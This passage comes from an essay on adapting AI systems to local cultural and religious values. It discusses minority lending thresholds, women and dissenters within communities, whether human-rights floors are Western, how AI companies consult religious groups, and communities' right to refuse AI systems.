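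Leibo and colleagues also say that standards of evidence vary between cultures as much as other norms do, and that they would not assume convergence on any kind of question. The cooperative's members could then argue that their elders' word outweighs the repayment records. Leibo and colleagues do accept that better information can settle some disagreements, and this looks like one of them. But OpenAI's rule that localisation must not change the balance of facts would protect the minority better here, because the case for the higher threshold depends on a false belief.

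### Women and dissenters within a community

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that giving cultural groups special rights can strengthen the members who already dominate those groups. Many cultural practices concern marriage, children and the home, so they affect women most, but a group's spokesmen are often older men. Okin wanted governments to consult women, especially younger women, before granting a group these rights.

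The same risk applies to local settings for AI, such as lending to households instead of individuals or telling a patient's family the diagnosis first.

The Muslim legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin relied on stereotypes of other religions. Many women value their traditions and argue for equality from within them. An outsider who overrides a community's choices in order to protect its women may be ignoring what those women want. This is a good reason to ask the women themselves, as Okin also proposed.

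People who leave a community can lose their family, home and job, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by defenders of group authority, that dissenters are free to leave. A system can instead let dissenters opt out of the community's setting without leaving the community. For example, a patient could choose to hear her diagnosis before her relatives do, as long as the system kept her choice from them.

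An opt-out also helps answer the objection that localisation treats cultures as uniform. The philosopher Uma Narayan criticised the "package picture" of cultures, in which each is a sealed bundle of values belonging to one group. Leaders can use this picture to present their own preferences as tradition and any change they dislike as foreign. A setting labelled "Confucian" or "Islamic" would be open to the same abuse. It would be more honest to describe what the setting does, such as "relatives hear the diagnosis first", and to say who chose it and when they will review it.

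However, some decisions cannot be left to individual choice. The cooperative can send letters in whatever style each applicant prefers, but it has to rank all the applicants by one set of rules. Applicants who dislike the rules need a way to challenge them.

### Is a human-rights floor Western?

OpenAI says human rights are paramount to its mission, and the Oversight Board wants AI companies to apply international human rights law. Critics have long suspected that such standards are Western values presented as universal. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration of rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a year later, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

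People from outside the West helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Many African and Asian countries accepted human rights treaties after independence. An idea's origin also doesn't settle who may use it. When Ambedkar and others wrote a ban on untouchability into India's constitution, they were protecting Indians from other Indians. The minority in the lending case would have little reason to care whether the principle that protected them was Western.

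The objection has more force against those who interpret and enforce the floor. The Oversight Board relies on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Cambodia, Thailand and Turkey have ratified but China and Saudi Arabia have not. It can hold the first three governments to a commitment they made. An American company that wrote its own list of rights could not point to such a commitment. A company can reduce this problem by basing its floor on treaties, publishing its interpretations and letting outsiders challenge them. But treaties are agreements between governments, and a government may not represent its minorities.

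### Who speaks for a tradition?

AI companies have begun to ask religious groups for advice. *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an October Associated Press report in Fortune, says that Anthropic has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company has not listed the traditions it consulted. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion who attended one of the meetings, was impressed by how seriously the company's staff engaged with religion.

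In the same report, the anthropologist Webb Keane warns against treating religion as a "rule book". Keane says this picture best fits religions with scriptures, which in practice means mainly the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). A company that looks for principles in every tradition may therefore distort those that people practise mainly through ritual and relationships. For example, it would distort *li*, the Confucian idea of ritual propriety. The same criticism applies to Yaacov's local layer if its information about a religion comes mainly from that religion's texts.

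Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The remark was loose, but averaging is a poor way to handle contradictory views. Suppose 60% of users want doctors to tell the patient about a diagnosis first, and 40% want them to tell the family first. A chatbot that always gave the majority's answer would suit 60% of users. One that gave the two answers at random in those proportions would suit only 52%. Asking users which they prefer would suit nearly all of them.

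Whoever sets the weights also decides how much each tradition matters. Weighting religions by their number of followers gives small ones almost no influence. Giving each religion equal weight avoids this, but someone must then decide whether Sunni and Shia Islam count as one religion or two.

Ahmad suggests that hospitals set up "Ethics Translation Boards" to oversee the design, deployment and monitoring of AI surrogates, but does not say who would sit on them or what powers they would have. If a hospital chose the members, it could pick clergy who agreed with it. If religious leaders chose the members, Okin's objection would apply.

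A hospital could instead draw some of the board's members by lot from its patients and their families. A larger board would be more likely to include people who dissent from their community's leaders. If 20% of a community dissents, a random group of five has a 33% chance of including no dissenters, while a group of twelve has a 7% chance. Even on the larger board, the dissenters would usually be outvoted, so the board should publish their reasons along with its decision. Scholars and clergy could explain the tradition to the other members without having the final say. People who believe that trained scholars should decide religious questions would object, and the hospital could not satisfy them without giving those scholars power over patients who disagree.

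### Refusing the system

A board that can only adjust an AI surrogate's settings cannot decide that the hospital should not use one at all. Ahmad accepts that this decision may be right, writing that nobody should use such systems if they prove unsafe, untrustworthy or incompatible with human dignity. Barcomb and colleagues, who criticised fairness testing, also defend a community's right to refuse.

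An individual's refusal is the easiest to justify, since it need not limit anyone else's choices. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right to avoid decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. But refusing has to be practical. If the AI processes a loan application in a minute and a human officer takes three months, most people who need the money will let the AI decide.

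Collective refusal can prevent harms that individuals cannot avoid. One resident cannot opt out of predictive policing, because the police patrol the whole street. But a town council that rejected an AI lender might leave the town's minority with only the local moneylender, who could discriminate more than the software does. The council should therefore find out who would lose from a ban, and individuals should remain free to use outside services where this does not harm their neighbours.

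The supplier of a model can refuse too. If the cooperative insisted on a higher threshold for the minority, the supplier could withdraw its service. That would keep the supplier from taking part in the discrimination, but the cooperative could apply the same threshold with a spreadsheet. Only someone with authority over the cooperative, such as a regulator or a court, could make it stop.
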